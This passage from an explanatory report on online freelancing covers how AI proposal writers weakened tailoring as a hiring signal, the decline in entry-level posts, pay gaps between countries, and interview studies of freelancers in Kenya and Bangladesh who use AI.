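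Two studies of Freelancer.com include the proposals that freelancers sent, and they give a clearer picture of how AI weakened a signal.

A tailored proposal helps a client choose only if good applicants are more likely than weak ones to write one. Suppose ten people apply for a job, and four of them would do it well. Three of those four write a proposal tailored to the client's problem, and the fourth sends a standard one. Of the six weaker applicants, one writes a tailored proposal and five send a standard one. A client who picks a tailored proposal has a 75% chance of getting a good freelancer, against 40% for a random pick from all ten. Once an AI tool writes tailored proposals for all ten, picking a tailored one also gives the client a 40% chance.

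In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how well this signal worked before and after ChatGPT. They used 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored each proposal on nine questions, including whether the applicant had read the post and understood the task. When a proposal was almost identical to another by the same person, the researchers set its tailoring scores to zero.

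Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job post improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Clients had good reason to care about tailoring, because tailored proposals took more effort and applicants who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job. Even so, applicants spent an average of only 88 seconds reading the post and writing the proposal, and half spent 42 seconds or less.

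After ChatGPT was released, clients were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, better tailoring was associated with less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average pay fell by 5%, because able freelancers, who tend to charge more, now had to compete on price with people clients couldn't tell apart from them. Clients were about as well off as before, since they paid less for worse work. The simulation probably overstates the effects in a real market, where clients can message applicants or pay for a trial. Galdin and Silbert also inferred ability from how freelancers bid and how much effort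 they put into proposals, rather than from assessments of finished work.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when Freelancer.com introduced an AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. With one click, the tool wrote a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Only members on the more expensive plans could use it, and clients couldn't see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023.

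About 65% of freelancers with access tried the tool, and it produced roughly one in six proposals. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of these to the client within a minute of clicking to use the tool. The tool more than doubled the word overlap between proposals and their job posts. Freelancers who had written generic letters improved the most, so proposals became more alike.

The next table shows how the link between each signal and a client's decision to contact an applicant changed.

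| Signal | Change after the tool's release |
|---|---|
| Tailoring, all proposals | −52% |
| Tailoring, proposals written with the tool | −70% |
| Tailoring, proposals written without it | −36% |
| Reputation on the site | +22% |

Freelancers who didn't use the tool also lost much of the benefit of a tailored letter. Some of them may have used ChatGPT, but a client who can't tell which letters were written with AI has to be sceptical of them all. The benefit fell by 51% among clients who had hired before and by 28.5% among those who hadn't, probably because experienced clients could see how much the applications had changed.

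Despite this, Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs led to a hire or a finished project, or in what freelancers bid. Clients seem to have compensated by relying more on freelancers' past work. Five months may also have been too short for lower-quality matches or price competition to show up.

Their result for reputation appears to contradict Siddiq and Zhang, whose figures show reputation losing importance. The Freelancer.com evidence is stronger because it compares applicants for actual jobs and doesn't mix their chances with overall demand for their trade. However, the result applies only to which applicants clients contacted, since the link between reputation and who got the job didn't change detectably. The evidence is also from 2023, when AI could do much less of the work itself, so clients may since have decided that a long record is no longer worth paying extra for.

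The figures from Freelancer.com are ambiguous about how much price matters. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, the lowest bidder won 24% of the jobs that clients awarded before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards, which suggests that price doesn't decide everything. But the average number of applicants per job rose from 29 to 63, so the lowest bidder had to compete against more than twice as many people.

Freelancers can still improve their chances by editing the tool's draft. In Cui and colleagues' data, about three extra minutes of editing was associated with an increase of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, which averaged 0.44% for AI-assisted bids. Editing probably explains only part of the difference, because the same freelancer may spend longer on bids for jobs that suit them.

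### Fewer posts for beginners

If clients now rely less on letters and more on past work, a newcomer's first rating matters more, but the jobs best suited to earning one are becoming scarcer. The most widely repeated figures come from the data company Vollna. As 虎嗅网 reports them, clients labelled almost 15% of Upwork posts as entry-level in 2024 and less than 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of such posts fell 29.3%, from 106,485 to 75,268, compared with a 19.1% fall for all posts.

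虎嗅网 doesn't specify which period the figure of 106,485 covers. It could be the first half of 2025, since Vollna counted 2.2 million posts that year, and 9% of that is about 198,000, or 99,000 per half-year.

The drop from 15% to 9% implies that entry-level posts fell by at least 40% in a single year, even if the total number of posts stayed the same. Clients choose the label, so some of the drop could come from a change in how they describe jobs. For example, a client who lets software draft a post may accept whatever level it suggests. The label also doesn't show whom the client hired, and a newcomer can win a job marked "intermediate". Still, the decline fits Upwork's account of losing contracts worth $500 or less, and it would be surprising if beginners' jobs had not declined too.

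Among Upwork's IT and networking posts that involve AI skills, only about 4% are entry-level and nearly 47% are for experts, 虎嗅网 reports.

Meanwhile, more newcomers are competing for each job. In Galdin and Silbert's sample of coding jobs, people who had never been hired on the site sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterwards. Total applications also rose, so the average number of these newcomers applying for each job increased from 3.6 to 13.

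Winning a first job can therefore take a long time. In early 2023, before Freelancer.com released its AI tool, about one in 170 bids (0.59%) in Cui and colleagues' data won the job. A free member could send only six bids a month, so sending 170 would take more than two years. A member paying $8.95 a month could send 100 bids a month and would need less than two months. These are averages for all applicants, and a worker without ratings would normally have to wait longer or pay more.

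Siddiq and Zhang's results are little evidence that newcomers will find work more easily, although UCLA Anderson Review describes work as moving to less experienced freelancers. Every freelancer in the sample had already started a contract in 2022, and 98% had received at least one score from a client. Clients may have become more willing to choose a freelancer with ten good reviews over one with a hundred, but that doesn't mean they will choose one with no reviews.

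Small jobs used to give clients a cheap way to test a freelancer they did not know. A client who risked $20 on a product description found out whether the freelancer was reliable, and the freelancer got a rating. If a language model writes the description, the client saves most of the $20, but no freelancer earns a rating. The next job that needs a person may be worth $500, and few clients would risk that on a freelancer who has no ratings.

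Some of the older evidence suggests ways around this. Clients depend less on a verified history when they can monitor the work, as they can on hourly contracts. Newcomers may therefore do better to look for hourly work, even though AI tools make fixed prices more attractive to established freelancers. Joining an agency with an established record can also help. Clients who run paid trials like the one for the town budgets could write a detailed public review for everyone who did well, including those they didn't keep. This would take a few minutes and give several people the kind of start that Pallais gave the 952 workers she hired.

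## Why the same remote work pays differently by country

Two freelancers with equally good reviews can earn very different amounts for the same work if they live in different countries. On one of the largest online marketplaces, Indian freelancers earned on average about a third of what Americans did. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues, 2023) investigates the causes of such gaps on a site where freelancers worldwide compete for the same jobs and set their prices in US dollars.

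The researchers collected public profiles in January 2019 and November 2020, and kept those of 100,023 freelancers in 183 countries who had earned money on the site. More than 60% lived in India, the United States, the Philippines, Pakistan or Ukraine. Over half of the clients were American, and in 87% of the jobs the client and freelancer lived in different countries. The median freelancer asked for $18 an hour. Job histories, available for 30,520 of the freelancers, show that clients paid about 2% less than the posted rate on average.

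### How much country explains

The researchers fitted a formula that predicts hourly pay from where the freelancer and client live and from the freelancer's occupation, experience, ratings, test scores and availability. The table shows how much of the variation in pay each part accounts for.

| Part of the formula | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Freelancer's country | 23% |
| Freelancer's other recorded traits | 17% |
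| Overlap between the two | 15% |
| Client's country | Less than 1% |
| Unexplained | 45% |

The overlap exists because freelancers in high-paying countries also tend to have traits that clients pay more for. If the overlap is split evenly between country and the other recorded traits, the freelancer's country accounts for about 31% of the variation in pay, more than all those traits combined.

Pay rises with national income. Among freelancers with similar traits, those in a country with 1% more income per person earn about 0.22% more. For any two countries, the predicted gap is

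ratio of pay = (ratio of income per person)^0.22

The exponent falls to 0.15 when the researchers compare only freelancers who worked for the same client. Some of the gap therefore seems to arise because freelancers in richer countries work for clients who pay everyone more, although this comparison uses fewer than half of the jobs.

| Income per person in the richer country | Predicted extra pay | Predicted extra pay from the same client |
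|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 16% | 11% |
| 4 times as high | 36% | 23% |
| 32 times as high | 114% | 68% |

The last row roughly matches the gap between the United States and India at the time. The formula predicts that Americans would earn just over twice as much as Indians, but they earned about three times as much. Indians made up a fifth of the site's freelancers and did half of its software jobs. Having so many people offer the same skills may have pushed their pay below what the formula predicts.

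The exponent relating freelancers' asking rates to national income is 0.25 without any adjustment for occupation, experience or ratings, so differences in these explain little of the link. The exponent is 0.22 after adjusting for distance, time zones and a shared language. Even within the United States, where freelancers share a currency and mostly a language, those in richer states ask for more, with an exponent of 0.26.

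### How local jobs affect online pay

Suppose a bookkeeper in Manila could earn $4 an hour at a local firm, and an equally skilled one in Toronto could earn $25. Those local wages largely set each person's reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept for online work. The bookkeeper in Manila would therefore gain from an online job that pays $10 an hour, while the one in Toronto would turn it down.

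If clients saw freelancers in different countries as interchangeable, they would all try to hire in cheaper places such as Manila, and pay there would rise until the difference disappeared. In Brinatti and colleagues' model, this happens only partly. Clients move only some of their work to a country when its freelancers become cheaper, and only some workers leave local jobs for online ones when online pay rises.

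Suppose that when a country's online pay rises by 1%, the number of its people who want to work online rises by *S*%, while clients' demand for them falls by *D*%. A 1% rise in local pay then raises online pay by

*S* ÷ (*S* + *D*) %

If clients switched countries for the smallest saving, *D* would be very large and local pay would have almost no effect on online pay. If freelancers switched between local and online jobs for the smallest gain, online pay would follow local pay. An effect of 0.2 means clients respond about four times as strongly as freelancers, since 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2.

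The link with national income could also come from skill, if freelancers in richer countries do better work in ways that ratings and tests miss. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at exchange rates. When a currency falls, local jobs pay less in dollars, but freelancers' skills don't change. If skill explained the whole gap, their dollar pay on the marketplace should stay the same.

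The researchers tracked 88,399 changes in hourly pay from one job to the next between 2012 and 2020. A 1% fall in a country's currency lowered its freelancers' dollar pay by about 0.2%. This is close to the link between pay and national income, where 1% higher income goes with 0.22% higher pay.

### A 10% fall in the currency

Suppose an Indian freelancer earns $10 an hour, or 800 rupees at 80 to the dollar, and the rupee then loses 10% of its value in dollars. Using the estimate of 0.203, her dollar pay falls to

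$10 × 0.9^0.203 = $9.79

A dollar now buys 88.9 rupees, so she earns 870 rupees an hour, 8.8% more than before. A colleague with a local salary still earns the same amount in rupees. If local prices rise by 4%, the estimates imply she would earn about 878 rupees, which buys 5.5% more than her old pay did. The estimated effect of inflation is much less certain than that of the exchange rate.

Her lower dollar price also affects her competitors. When average pay in a line of work changes by 1%, an individual freelancer's pay changes by about 0.74%. Indian freelancers did 51% of the software jobs in the sample, so a fall of 2.1% in their dollar pay would lower an American programmer's pay by

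0.74 × 0.51 × 2.1% = 0.8%

or 40 cents on $50 an hour. In writing and translation, where Indians did only 11% of the jobs, the same fall would cost an American on $50 about 9 cents. Both figures leave out later rounds, in which Indian freelancers respond to the Americans' lower prices. As a check, the researchers tested whether pay also responds to pay in an unrelated line of work, and found no detectable effect.

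Stanton and Thomas, in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, found a weaker exchange-rate effect in 4.4 million applications on a large marketplace between 2008 and 2010. Their estimate of 0.087 implies that the Indian freelancer would cut her price by only 0.9%. In their 2023 survey of 113 freelancers, 82% of those in countries that don't use the dollar said the exchange rate affected their bids. Clients also told them that screenshots of freelancers' screens often showed exchange-rate calculators.

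If local pay has an effect of 0.2, it can explain nearly all of the 36% gap between two countries when one has four times the income of the other. At 0.087, it explains a gap of only 13%, so skill could explain more of the difference. The lower estimate may understate the long-run effect, because freelancers don't change their prices every time the currency moves. Posted rates on the site Brinatti and colleagues studied also responded by only 0.084.

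### The same dollars at local prices

A freelancer who earns $10 an hour where prices are half the US level can buy as much as an American who earns $20. Brinatti and colleagues found that freelancers earn about 0.52% less online in a country where prices are 1% lower, so pay falls by less than prices do. The table applies this to a job that pays an American $20 an hour.

| Local prices | What $10 buys, at US prices | Predicted hourly pay | What that pay buys, at US prices |
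|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the US | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| Half the US level | $20 | $14 | $28 |
| A quarter of the US level | $40 | $9.70 | $39 |

On average, freelancers in cheaper countries earn fewer dollars but can buy more with an hour's pay, though this won't be true everywhere. An Indian freelancer earning a third of American pay could buy more than an American only if Indian prices were less than a third of US prices. Low price levels in poor countries partly reflect cheap rent, haircuts and bus fares, while a laptop, a software subscription or a bidding token may cost as much as in the United States.

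Hourly pay is also a poor guide to income if a freelancer finds little work. Freelancers in the sample had earned an average of $18,667 on the site, six to nine times the annual income per person in India, Pakistan or the Philippines. But the median was only $4,000, and both figures cover everything a freelancer had ever earned on the site, perhaps over several years.

### Why clients pay more than they have to

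Lee (2024), in *Discussion of The International Price of Remote Work*, argued that tests on the site may not fully capture skill, so freelancers in rich countries may be more skilled. Lee suggested checking whether people earn more after moving to a richer country, since moving wouldn't change their skill. Lee also objected that the model assumes clients don't see freelancers from different countries as interchangeable, without explaining why a firm would pay more for the same work.

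The exchange-rate test answers the first objection only if nothing else changes when the currency does. A war or financial crisis can weaken a currency and also make clients wary of hiring in the country, so dollar pay would drop for both reasons. Lee noted that this assumption is safer over short periods, but freelancers may go a long time between jobs.

Stanton and Thomas partly explain why clients don't always hire equally good freelancers who charge less. Clients in their data seriously considered only about 18 applicants before deciding, mostly those who applied early. When they hired, they chose from the cheapest tenth of applicants only slightly more than 10% of the time. A moderately better profile (one standard deviation higher on an index of traits clients could see) helped an applicant as much as a 38% lower price. Such clients can easily miss an equally good freelancer who charges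 half as much, or doubt their quality because of the low price.

### Discrimination where everyone shares a language

An American client who avoids Filipino applicants may be prejudiced or expect trouble with language and time zones. Galperin and Greppi (2017), in *Geographical Discrimination in Digital Labor Platforms*, removed much of this ambiguity by studying Nubelo, a marketplace for Spanish speakers. About two-thirds of its clients were in Spain, and most of its freelancers were in Spain or Latin America.

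Freelancers in Spain made up 37% of the total but won 65% of the contracts from Spanish clients. The researchers then compared 46,799 bids on 2,500 jobs, allowing for price, speed of reply, work history, ratings and whether the client and freelancer had worked together before. An average bid had a 5.3% chance of success, and living outside Spain lowered that chance by 2.2 percentage points.

Galperin and Greppi call this 2.2-point gap a 42% penalty because 2.2 is 42% of 5.3, the average percentage chance for all bidders, including foreigners. The penalty is smaller when foreigners are compared with Spaniards alone. If half the bids came from abroad, a Spaniard's chance would be about 6.4% and a foreigner's 4.2%, which is 34% lower. An earlier study of the same site, *Discrimination in online contracting* (Galperin, Viecens and Greppi, 2015), put the penalty at 15% in its most cautious estimate.

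Some of the penalty arose because clients lacked information about applicants. The penalty hardly changed when the researchers allowed for work history and completed profiles, but it fell from 2.8 to 2.2 points once they included ratings. Economists call this statistical discrimination, in which clients who know little about an applicant rely on their beliefs about people from the applicant's country. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar pattern on oDesk, where a verified work history helped applicants from poorer countries most.

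The remaining 2.2 points could reflect prejudice, but they could also reflect factors missing from the data. For example, a shop in Madrid may want product descriptions in the Spanish of Spain, and writing was one of the largest categories on the site.

When clients hired a Spaniard, they turned down foreign bids that were about 14% lower. A client who paid a Spaniard €100 could have hired a foreigner for €86, so the premium was 16%. Discrimination can explain why the client refused the lower bid, but lower reservation wages may explain why the foreigner asked for less. Spain's income per person was about twice Argentina's, and the formula from Brinatti and colleagues predicts a gap of 16% between two such countries. The match is partly luck, since many other bidders lived in poorer countries than Argentina.

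Discrimination by nationality probably adds to a pay gap that local wages would create anyway. It can't explain why Americans in richer states ask for more, or why dollar pay moves with exchange rates.

### What AI writing tools could change

Many jobs that freelancers can do from anywhere still go to freelancers in the client's country. Brinatti and colleagues calculated how much of US clients' spending on each kind of work went to freelancers abroad.

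| Work | Share of US clients' spending that went abroad |
|---|---|
| Technical support | 93% |
| General translation | 84% |
| Data entry | 80% |
| Copywriting | 59% |
| Proofreading and editing | 55% |
| Grant writing | 29% |
| Corporate law | 24% |

Pay differed less between countries for the kinds of work that went abroad more often, though the link was fairly weak. If AI tools let a copywriter in Lahore write convincing American advertising, copywriting could become more like data entry, with more work going abroad and a smaller pay gap. The gap could narrow because American copywriters earn less, even if Pakistani copywriters earn no more. If greater competition lowered average pay for copywriting by 5%, an individual copywriter's pay would fall by 3.7%, based on the estimate of 0.74.

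Better English alone probably wouldn't close the pay gap between countries. Foreign freelancers were at a disadvantage on Nubelo even though they shared a language with their clients, and pay also differs between US states. An AI writing tool doesn't change what a freelancer could earn at a local firm. It may also hurt freelancers who already write excellent English, because their proposals would no longer stand out.

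The pay data in these studies end in 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether AI has changed the gaps. A direct test would compare pay gaps before and after the release, both in copywriting and in work where language matters less, such as 3D modelling.

AI could also widen pay differences within each country. Even before ChatGPT, Braesemann and colleagues found that freelancers with sought-after skills won the profitable jobs, while others faced intense competition for low-paid work. On the site that Brinatti and colleagues studied, posted rates ranged from $5 an hour near the bottom to $75 near the top.

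### Clients' power to set pay

Clients on Mechanical Turk set the price of each task, which can be as little as one cent, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workers can switch to another client's task with a click, so a client who pays badly should soon run out of workers.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated that the labour supply elasticity on Amazon Mechanical Turk is around 0.1, which means that a client who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of the labour on offer. Economists call this power over pay monopsony. They got similar estimates from a large collection of tasks on the site and from five experiments in which researchers had varied the pay at random.

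In the standard textbook model, a client who took full advantage of such power would pay

0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) = 9%

of what the work was worth. Few clients probably go that far, since they may not know how little their workers respond to pay, and some university researchers have to follow rules on fair payment. The low elasticity does suggest that many could pay less without noticing much difference.

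This power can keep pay low for everyone on Mechanical Turk, but it doesn't by itself make pay differ between countries, because a client there posts one price for every eligible worker, wherever they live. This power would create a gap only if workers in some countries had fewer alternatives and clients could offer those workers lower pay.

Freelancers on open marketplaces set their own prices, which gives them some power too. Stanton and Thomas estimate that hired freelancers earned 28% more than the lowest pay that would have made the job worthwhile. In their 2023 survey, freelancers said they had earned 38% more on their last hourly job than the least they would have accepted beforehand. The difference was only 15% when they were asked what they would accept knowing how the job had turned out, presumably because the work was harder than they had expected.

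### How clients and freelancers divide the gains

If a freelancer would have done a job for $7 an hour and receives $9, she gains $2 an hour. The client gains too if hiring her is better than not hiring on the site. Stanton and Thomas estimated both gains from the hires in their 2008–2010 data. They measured the client's gain by calculating how much more the chosen freelancer could have charged before the client preferred not to hire.

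Clients gained $2.27 for each hour of work and freelancers $1.97, so freelancers received 46% of the $4.24 total. That total leaves out the marketplace's 10% fee, about $1.14 an hour. If the whole fee counts as the marketplace's gain, freelancers received 37%, clients 42% and the marketplace 21%. The marketplace's true share was smaller, because it had costs to cover.

These are gains from jobs that led to a hire. Only 8% of the freelancers who applied for work got any in those 30 months, but all of them spent time applying, and clients spent time reading the applications.

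| | Clients | Freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from hires | $5.71 million | $4.52 million |
| Cost of searching or applying | $3.74 million | $2.62 million |
| What remains | $1.97 million | $1.90 million |

The estimate of freelancers' costs is based on an assumed five minutes per application. If each application took more than about 8.6 minutes, freelancers as a group would have lost by using the site. If each took 88 seconds, the average Galdin and Silbert measured for small coding jobs, applications would have cost less than $0.8 million and freelancers would have kept about $3.75 million. Either way, only the few who were hired gained anything, and the other 92% had costs but no income from the site.

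People in rich countries who lose work to freelancers abroad don't appear in these totals. Stanton and Thomas cite a survey in which only 15% of clients said they would have hired locally if the marketplace hadn't existed, which suggests that most of the jobs weren't taken from local workers. But clients may not know what they would have done, and the answer could be different for a large company that moves a whole department's work online.

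In dollars, the gains were larger for freelancers in the United States and Britain and mostly small in Bangladesh and the Philippines, where local jobs pay less and more freelancers do non-technical work. Russians gained a lot per hour because many of them did technical jobs. A 28% gain, for example, is worth $4.20 an hour to someone who would have worked for $15, but only 84 cents to someone who would have worked for $3. Where prices are a quarter of the US level, 84 cents buys as much as $3.36 does in the United States.

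## How freelancers in Nairobi and Bangladesh use and face AI

Freelancers in poorer countries win work from abroad partly because they charge less than people in the client's own country, but they can't undercut a chatbot. Two studies published in November 2026 describe how freelancers in Kenya and Bangladesh use chatbots themselves while their clients and competitors have the same tools.

In *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) modelled AI's effect on four kinds of freelance work: writing, transcription, web and software development, and virtual assistance (handling a client's email, calendar and other office tasks). Latif then compared the model with a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviews with 20 of them.

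### Change in the work and risk to income

Latif split each occupation into nine to eleven tasks. GPT-4 rated every task on five traits, such as how much it depends on context, and Latif adjusted ratings that didn't fit job posts or what freelancers had said. The model turns the ratings into scores between 0 and 1 for substitution, automation and enhancement. Substitution means that AI does most of a task in a person's place. Automation means that it also makes the decisions, and enhancement means that it helps the person do the task.

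The disruption score measures how much the work changes, for better or worse. For drafting an article, with scores of 0.45 for substitution, 0.29 for automation and 0.71 for enhancement, it is

1 − (1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.29) × (1 − 0.71) = 0.89

Three middling scores of 0.5 would give almost the same result, 0.88. All four occupations have disruption scores between 0.89 and 0.95, so the score is a poor guide to which freelancers are in trouble.

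The vulnerability score measures the risk AI poses to income. For a paid task, Latif adds substitution to 1.5 times automation, subtracts enhancement and rescales the result. Drafting scores 0.09, because AI mostly helps the writer, while writing code scores 0.81. Unpaid tasks have no income to lose, so only enhancement counts, and it lowers the score.

| | Unpaid share of work | Risk, paid tasks | Risk, unpaid tasks | Overall risk | Freelancers' worry about AI (0 to 4) |
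|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 35% | 0.32 | −0.45 | 0.05 | 2.44 |
| Virtual assistance | 20% | 0.42 | −0.66 | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Transcription | 32% | 0.53 | −0.41 | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Web and software development | 26% | 0.66 | −0.46 | 0.37 | 2.00 |

The overall risk is an average weighted by the paid and unpaid shares. For writing, it is 0.65 × 0.32 − 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.05.

### What time saved on proposals is worth

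The unpaid tasks include looking for jobs, writing proposals, sending invoices and updating a portfolio. Most studies of AI and jobs leave them out, although they take up much of a freelancer's week. Latif's way of counting them makes writers look safe largely because so much of their work is unpaid. If writers had the same unpaid share as virtual assistants, their risk would be 0.17, more than three times as high. A writer who had to send more proposals to win the same jobs would appear even safer.

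The saved time raises a freelancer's income if she can fill it with paid work. Suppose she works 40 hours a week, 28 of them paid at $5 an hour, and AI halves her 12 unpaid hours. If she finds six more hours of paid work, her weekly income rises from $140 to $170. If she doesn't, she still earns $140 but has six hours free. If her competitors also send more proposals, so that she needs twice as many to win a job, she again works 40 hours for $140.

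Evidence from Freelancer.com suggests that competition cancels some of the gain. Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the site's AI proposal writer raised a freelancer's chance of hearing from a client by about 5%, though this result is fragile. They also estimate that tailored proposals in general lost about half their value. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, freelancers as a group ended up 4% worse off even though they no longer spent effort on proposals.

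When Latif asked the Nairobi freelancers where AI could save them time, about 10% mentioned only finding and applying for jobs. Another 48% mentioned tasks such as doing research, coming up with ideas and writing messages to clients. Latif describes this work as largely unpaid too, although the model treats a writer's research as mostly paid.

### Where the Nairobi freelancers disagree with the scores

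Writers had the lowest risk score in the model but were the most worried about AI. Transcribers were the least worried, despite a higher risk score. Only 41 people in the four occupations answered, about ten per occupation, so small differences mean little. Still, the writers' worry fits the marketplace data better than their low risk score does, since job posts fell more for writing than for software after ChatGPT's release.

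Latif reads the average risk score of 0.21 as a sign that AI could suppress about a fifth of platform work, and notes that one study measured a similar fall in jobs. The match is weak evidence because the score depends on choices that Latif acknowledges involve subjective judgement, such as counting automation 1.5 times.

Overall, the freelancers were only moderately worried, and 41 of the 52 thought they could probably or definitely move to other work if AI replaced part of theirs. Those who had more control over their workload and were more satisfied with their finances were more confident about finding work over the next six months. Years of experience and worry about AI had no detectable relationship with this confidence. Latif's explanation is that freelancers with strong profiles have more work than they need and can do without some of it.

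In Latif's interviews, which use pseudonyms, Jasper, who runs a small web design firm, said his team used to build three websites a month and could now build three a week. Iris, a virtual assistant who had left a marketing job to care for a sick newborn, worried that clients would soon stop paying people in Kenya to test their apps. Marvin, a web developer, had noticed new jobs for Swahili speakers judging AI answers, part of the same trade that brought Sama's labelling contracts to Nairobi. He still expected AI to replace him eventually.

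Theo, a software developer, had seen writing jobs become scarce and then partly return when clients found that AI's text needed editing. In March 2024, he said AI was making everything easier. By the end of September, he was struggling to find software work and thinking of moving into video editing or marketing. Latif would have counted him as an optimist based on the first interview alone.

Latif also argues that low wages protect freelancers, because a client saves little by automating cheap labour. That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. In the town budget example, starting with AI was cheaper than using freelancers alone unless they earned less than about $2.14 an hour. Sierra, a customer support agent, kept her job when her American employer automated replies to customers, because someone still had to make the changes customers requested. Unlike her American colleagues,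 she had no medical benefits.

### Thirty interviews in Bangladesh

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in Bangla between May and August 2025. Hasan, who had freelanced for three years, found them through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups. Each had an active profile, at least three paid projects and more than $300 in earnings. Twenty-five were students. Eleven worked in design and media, nine in software and nine in marketing and writing, and one did small online tasks.

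Hasan asked freelancers whether AI had affected their work and how it might change freelancing. A language model sorted the 96 relevant answers by theme, and Hasan checked each classification and changed six. Twenty-one people used AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both.

Freelancers said AI saved them a lot of time. A web developer said ChatGPT wrote about 40% of her code, which she then edited. A graphic designer said a logo that used to take three to five days could take 15 minutes with AI, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result.

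Of the 16 who said AI was replacing work, 11 thought it mainly threatened something other than their own work. Five pointed to beginners or people who didn't update their skills, three to basic tasks such as simple logos, and three to other fields. One web developer thought AI was very bad for designers and writers, but that web work was still in demand.

Only three people talked directly about falling prices. Sajjad, who had moved from design to academic writing, said freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. Israt, who does marketing, said that when she asked clients why they had offered less, they told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can get a lower price by saying this even if they are wrong or haven't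 tried it.

Four participants said clients' expectations had changed too. Some clients briefed a designer with AI-generated ideas, which she then had to redo. Others built 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, got stuck, and needed a fairly senior developer to finish it.

### Why refusing AI doesn't protect one freelancer

Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each uses AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients use it too, the work looks easier and its price falls. A freelancer who refuses to use AI can't stop this, because the price depends on what everyone else does.

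Suppose a simple logo takes three hours by hand and one hour with AI. These times are invented, but the prices are in the range Sajjad described.

| Price of a logo | Hourly pay without AI | Hourly pay with AI |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.67 | $5.00 |
| $2 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| $1 | $0.33 | $1.00 |

At any given price per logo, a designer earns three times as much per hour with AI as she does by hand. But if the price falls from $5 to $1 because everyone uses AI, she earns less per hour than she did by hand at $5. Even at $2, she has to sell two and a half times as many logos to earn the same total as before.

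Refusing to use AI could benefit the designer if some clients wanted handmade work and could tell they were getting it, or if the designer moved to work that AI does badly. Sajjad chose the second option and moved to academic writing, though that may not have been a safe choice.

None of the 30 freelancers said their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and Hasan presents the bind as a hypothesis. One way to test it would be to track what clients offer for the same task over several years. Cheaper labour and template sites could also have pushed down the price of logos, and Sajjad himself put new freelancers first among the causes.

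### From producing work to checking it

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), a position paper from August, argues that jobs like finishing a client's half-built software gradually make freelancers less skilled. Clients produce a first draft with AI and pay a freelancer less to correct it than they once paid for original work. Freelancers learn mostly through paid jobs, so a writer who spends her days correcting AI drafts gets less practice at writing. Rajpal expects that when AI gets good enough to do the checking, she will have lost her old skill without gaining a new one.

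Rajpal's best precedent is translation, where agencies have for years paid people less to correct machine translations than to translate from scratch. A lower price doesn't always mean lower hourly pay. If a translator earns $100 for five hours of work, correcting a machine's version for $40 pays more per hour if it takes less than two hours. Rajpal argues that correcting often takes longer than clients assume, because a fluent sentence can hide a wrong meaning.

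The evidence about freelancers comes partly from interviews that Rajpal has not yet published. The claim about lost skill is a prediction, and several experiments are relevant to it.

In a trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers used an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz right afterwards, those with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill most needed for checking code. Scores also seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, while four who let it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant.

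*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in maths and reading with 1,222 people. AI improved their results at first, but they did worse and gave up more easily once they lost access to it.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after researchers took the AI away, and less educated participants kept some of their gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI learned more in the same time and still knew more a week later.

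AI can therefore help or hurt learning, and people who hand it the whole task probably learn least. But these experiments tested people soon after they had used AI. Rajpal's claim is about experienced translators and writers who spend years correcting machine output, and none of the experiments followed such people. His argument also assumes that clients think almost anyone can do the checking, but the half-built software described in Hasan's interviews needed a senior developer.

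AI also helps some people take on new work. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 37% described doing things they couldn't do before. These developers have colleagues and a salary while they learn. For freelancers, the best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who found a move into programming after ChatGPT's release. Among those most exposed to AI, top-rated freelancers increased programming's share of their bids by about 19%, and the rest by only 5%. Freelancers who stayed in exposed work earned 20.8% less than they otherwise would have, while those who switched had no detectable loss. Some of that difference may be because better freelancers were more likely to switch. Bidding for programming jobs also doesn't prove that someone has learned to program.

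Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 for *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026). Many used AI to plan their learning and practise in private, but didn't trust it as their main teacher because they had to check what it told them. They aimed for skills they could sell soon, but had no credible way to prove to clients what they had learned with AI. Taking a job to prove a new skill is risky because one bad rating can lose them later work.

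### The people who had already left

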